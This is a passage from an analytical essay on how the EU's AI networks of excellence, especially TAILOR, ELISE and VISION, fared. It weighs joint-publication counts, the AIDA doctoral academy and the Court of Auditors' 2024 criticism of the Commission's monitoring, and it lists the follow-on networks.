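"More than 14" is an odd threshold, which suggests that someone counted 14 or 15 joint articles and suspected there were others. All three figures are lower bounds, so the true proportions could be higher or lower than they imply. If the real numbers are close to the stated ones, about one article in seven was joint. Even if each joint article linked a different pair of partners, only about 15 of the 1,431 possible pairs wrote together. Partners as different as Volkswagen and academic logic groups would not all be expected to write together, but this is still a small beginning.

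The figure shows that some partners collaborated during the pandemic, but not that they were new to each other. The timing suggests that many were not, since research often takes a year or more to go from an idea to a published article, and the quickest joint papers probably came from people who already knew each other. Because of this delay, a low count at month 18 is not strong evidence that the network was failing.

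The count also covers only papers written jointly by different partner organisations. A paper by two Italian partners would add to it without crossing a border. A paper by a machine-learning group and a logic group at the same university would not, although TAILOR was founded to bring those two fields together. The count would also exclude a paper by one partner and one of the hundred or so network members.

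According to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*, the four first-generation networks had produced close to 4,000 high-quality publications by the end. That is an average of about 1,000 each. At its early pace, TAILOR would have produced only about 270 in four years, so either it sped up a great deal or the other networks published far more.

The total also works out at about €12,000 of grant money per publication. A junior researcher costing €65,000 a year would have to produce more than five papers a year to match that. So other funders probably paid for most of the work, and many of the papers might well have been written without the networks. The Commission doesn't say how many of the papers had authors from more than one laboratory.

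The connectivity fund is better evidence of new links in one respect, because each research visit had to connect a TAILOR laboratory with one outside the network. AI4Europe's *New projects funded by TAILOR Connectivity Fund* (2022) announced a round of awards in April 2022, soon after the 18 months ended, and researchers could keep applying for another two years. But visits required an invitation, which favours people who have already met.

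### What the rival networks built together

The clearest change was in relations between CLAIRE and ELLIS, which had failed to merge their bids in 2019. Their networks founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) with the other two networks and VISION. The European Commission credits AIDA with a standardised PhD curriculum, exchanges for junior and senior researchers, and summer schools.

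TAILOR and ELISE also led work on a joint research agenda, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which covers VISION's final year. The networks launched the agenda with the Commission in Brussels on 4 July 2023. The AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), the industry and research body that advises the Commission on funding priorities, drew on it when updating its own agenda. The 2024 version has nine research challenges and adds safe and trustworthy foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots) as a new priority.

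An agenda this broad is fairly easy to agree on, since a laboratory can endorse it without changing its own plans. It also came two months before the end of TAILOR's original three years, too late to guide most of the work. Still, leading a shared document four years after the failed merger is real progress, though the Commission was paying VISION to bring it about. VISION arranged quarterly meetings of the project coordinators and monthly meetings of the project managers, and it is unclear how many of these would continue without a grant.

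Cooperation was more durable within ELLIS than between the associations. ELISE's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on CORDIS reports that the ELLIS PhD programme would continue after the project. The programme had recruited 434 doctoral students and postdocs, against a target of 200, from more than 8,000 applicants. Their advisers came from 132 institutions and companies in 17 countries. ELISE also helped set up a permanent organisation, ELLIS Areas, with committees for research, doctoral training, membership and fundraising.

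This is stronger evidence than TAILOR's article count, because ELISE had set a numerical target in its proposal and the programme was meant to continue after the grant ended. But it is unclear how much the grant contributed. Dividing all €12 million among the 434 recruits would give each about €28,000, less than half the annual cost of a junior researcher, and ELLIS's units had committed far more than the grant from their own money before ELISE began. The programme also connected people within machine learning, so it did more to link researchers across countries than across disciplines.

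There is less evidence on whether the network brought disciplines together. Among the first networks' results, the Commission lists greater transparency through "hybrid AI", which generally means combining learning with explicit knowledge, but some researchers were already doing this before TAILOR. In its final report, VISION still called the European AI community fragmented and thought this particularly harmful where research needs methods from more than one area of AI. VISION may have carried this description over from its proposal rather than written it as a judgment on four years of work. It appears in the passage on the project's background, where VISION also still "aims" to unite the community.

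A map of who worked with whom would have helped. VISION built a map, but Lazo (2024) still described it as a prototype in *AI research & innovation ecosystem mapping* on 18 June 2024, ten weeks before TAILOR ended. The survey behind it asked organisations about their research topics, application areas, staff numbers and network membership. The answers can help a researcher find a partner, but they don't show whether two organisations have collaborated. The prototype came five years after member states were due to map their research centres.

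### What the auditors found

The main outside assessment is the European Court of Auditors' 2024 report on the EU's ambitions in AI, *Ambiția UE în ceea ce privește inteligența artificială*. The auditors examined Commission documents and data, interviewed officials, and surveyed 27 national authorities, of which 20 replied. They also studied ten completed Horizon 2020 projects on the environment, smart mobility and industrial robotics, and visited four of them. TAILOR was still running and belonged to none of these fields. The audit therefore assesses the policy around the networks more than the work of any particular network.

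The auditors list TAILOR as running from 2020 to 2024 with a grant of €12 million, so the extra year apparently brought no new money.

In the Commission's favour, the auditors found that 42% of Horizon 2020 grants for AI had recipients in at least three member states, compared with 28% across the whole programme. Cooperation reached every member state but was more common among the richer ones. The higher share for AI could mean that AI researchers were unusually willing to work across borders, or that more of the AI money went through types of grant that require international consortia. Either way, the figure counts shared grants, whose recipients may have done little research together.

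The auditors also found that the Commission's plans set no research priorities for AI and relied on the networks alone to encourage countries to coordinate their research agendas. The expert group of member states might have done this, but it did not discuss the research agenda apart from some initiatives on infrastructure. TAILOR could write a roadmap, but it had no say over national funders' plans.

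The auditors' criticism of the Commission's monitoring bears most directly on the call's last premise. The Commission had no performance targets or indicators for its AI grants under Horizon 2020, and no body coordinated the projects. It did not collect data on results after projects ended, so it could not tell whether cooperation lasted. As an example of poor coordination, the auditors cited three separate classifications of AI that the EU had paid for, one of which was VISION's.

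Industry took part in the networks but did not co-finance them. The auditors contrasted this with the United States, where companies have helped pay for federal AI institutes since 2020. They suggested that the American institutes' focus on particular sectors made them more relevant to business. They also wrote that the EU's networks did not yet specialise by sector, which is too sweeping, since AI4Media was devoted to the media.

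In its reply, the European Commission (2024) argued that it had used all available tools to monitor and steer its investments. It rejected the auditors' recommendation to set specific targets and indicators for AI. It wrote that the technology was changing so fast that such indicators might lose their relevance, and that they would add to grant holders' paperwork. It preferred the general indicators, such as publications and patents, used in Horizon Europe, the research programme that succeeded Horizon 2020.

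The worry about paperwork is reasonable, but the argument about fast change is weaker here, because it is as easy in 2026 as it was in 2019 to measure whether two laboratories have started writing papers together, whatever the subject. The Commission accepted that it should follow up results after projects end, and planned to send grant holders a questionnaire one to four years later. But that commitment covers Horizon Europe, and TAILOR's grant came from its predecessor, Horizon 2020.

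Member states' governments took a middle position in the Council's conclusions of November 2024. They agreed that measurable targets and indicators were needed, but wanted them designed to avoid adding to anyone's administrative burden, according to the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

### The networks that followed

In March 2020, CLAIRE described the €50 million as "seed funding", meant to prepare the ground for much larger investments in the near future, in the press release that DFKI distributed. The Commission did fund more networks, among them the four that the auditors list under Horizon Europe:

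| Network | Subject | Years | Grant (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Secure and safe AI | 2022–2025 | 7.4 |
| ENFIELD | Trustworthy and green AI | 2023–2026 | 11.3 |
| dAIEDGE | AI that runs on local devices | 2023–2026 | 10.7 |
| ELIAS | AI for sustainability | 2023–2027 | 11.0 |

The later networks together received about €40 million, less than the first four. The Commission puts its total investment at over €100 million for nine networks, including one for robotics. Funding for the networks did not grow as CLAIRE had hoped.

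EU spending on AI as a whole grew, though the auditors and the Commission disagree about how much. The auditors counted a total of €1.4 billion in signed grants for 2021 and 2022, the same total as for the previous three years. The Commission counted more than €3 billion made available through calls in 2021 and 2022. Neither attributed the growth to the networks.

The next stage is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. A 2026 call offers a grant to pilot its "Science for AI" pillar, so RAISE is at an early stage eight years after the Commission first promised to strengthen AI research centres and link them. Ideal-ist's *Interactive Technologies*, a guide for applicants to EU digital programmes, calls the future winners new AI networks of excellence and suggests that they might build on the results of the ICT-48 networks.

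The wording of the Commission's 2022 call, listed on CORDIS as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, is very weak evidence that the ICT-48 networks had failed. The Commission again wrote that "efforts are scattered" and wanted to overcome "the present fragmentation of AI research in Europe", but it attributed this diagnosis to the same 2018 documents as before and cited no new measurement. The networks were also at most about two years old, and the pandemic had taken up much of that time. The wording does suggest that the Commission was willing to fund more networks before finding out whether the first ones had worked.

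There is more support for the other reading, that the Commission was building up a policy in stages. In the 2022 call, the Commission required new networks to complement the earlier ones and set aside work for keeping their activities consistent. It also asked for quantitative indicators of scientific progress. VISION's map covered all nine networks, including those that started after TAILOR.

Each new network also adds a consortium with its own agenda and name, which someone has to coordinate with the rest. VISION spent part of its final year designing a common visual identity for the networks. The policy can keep expanding while the laboratories remain as scattered as before, and the Commission set no baseline in 2019 against which to measure any change.
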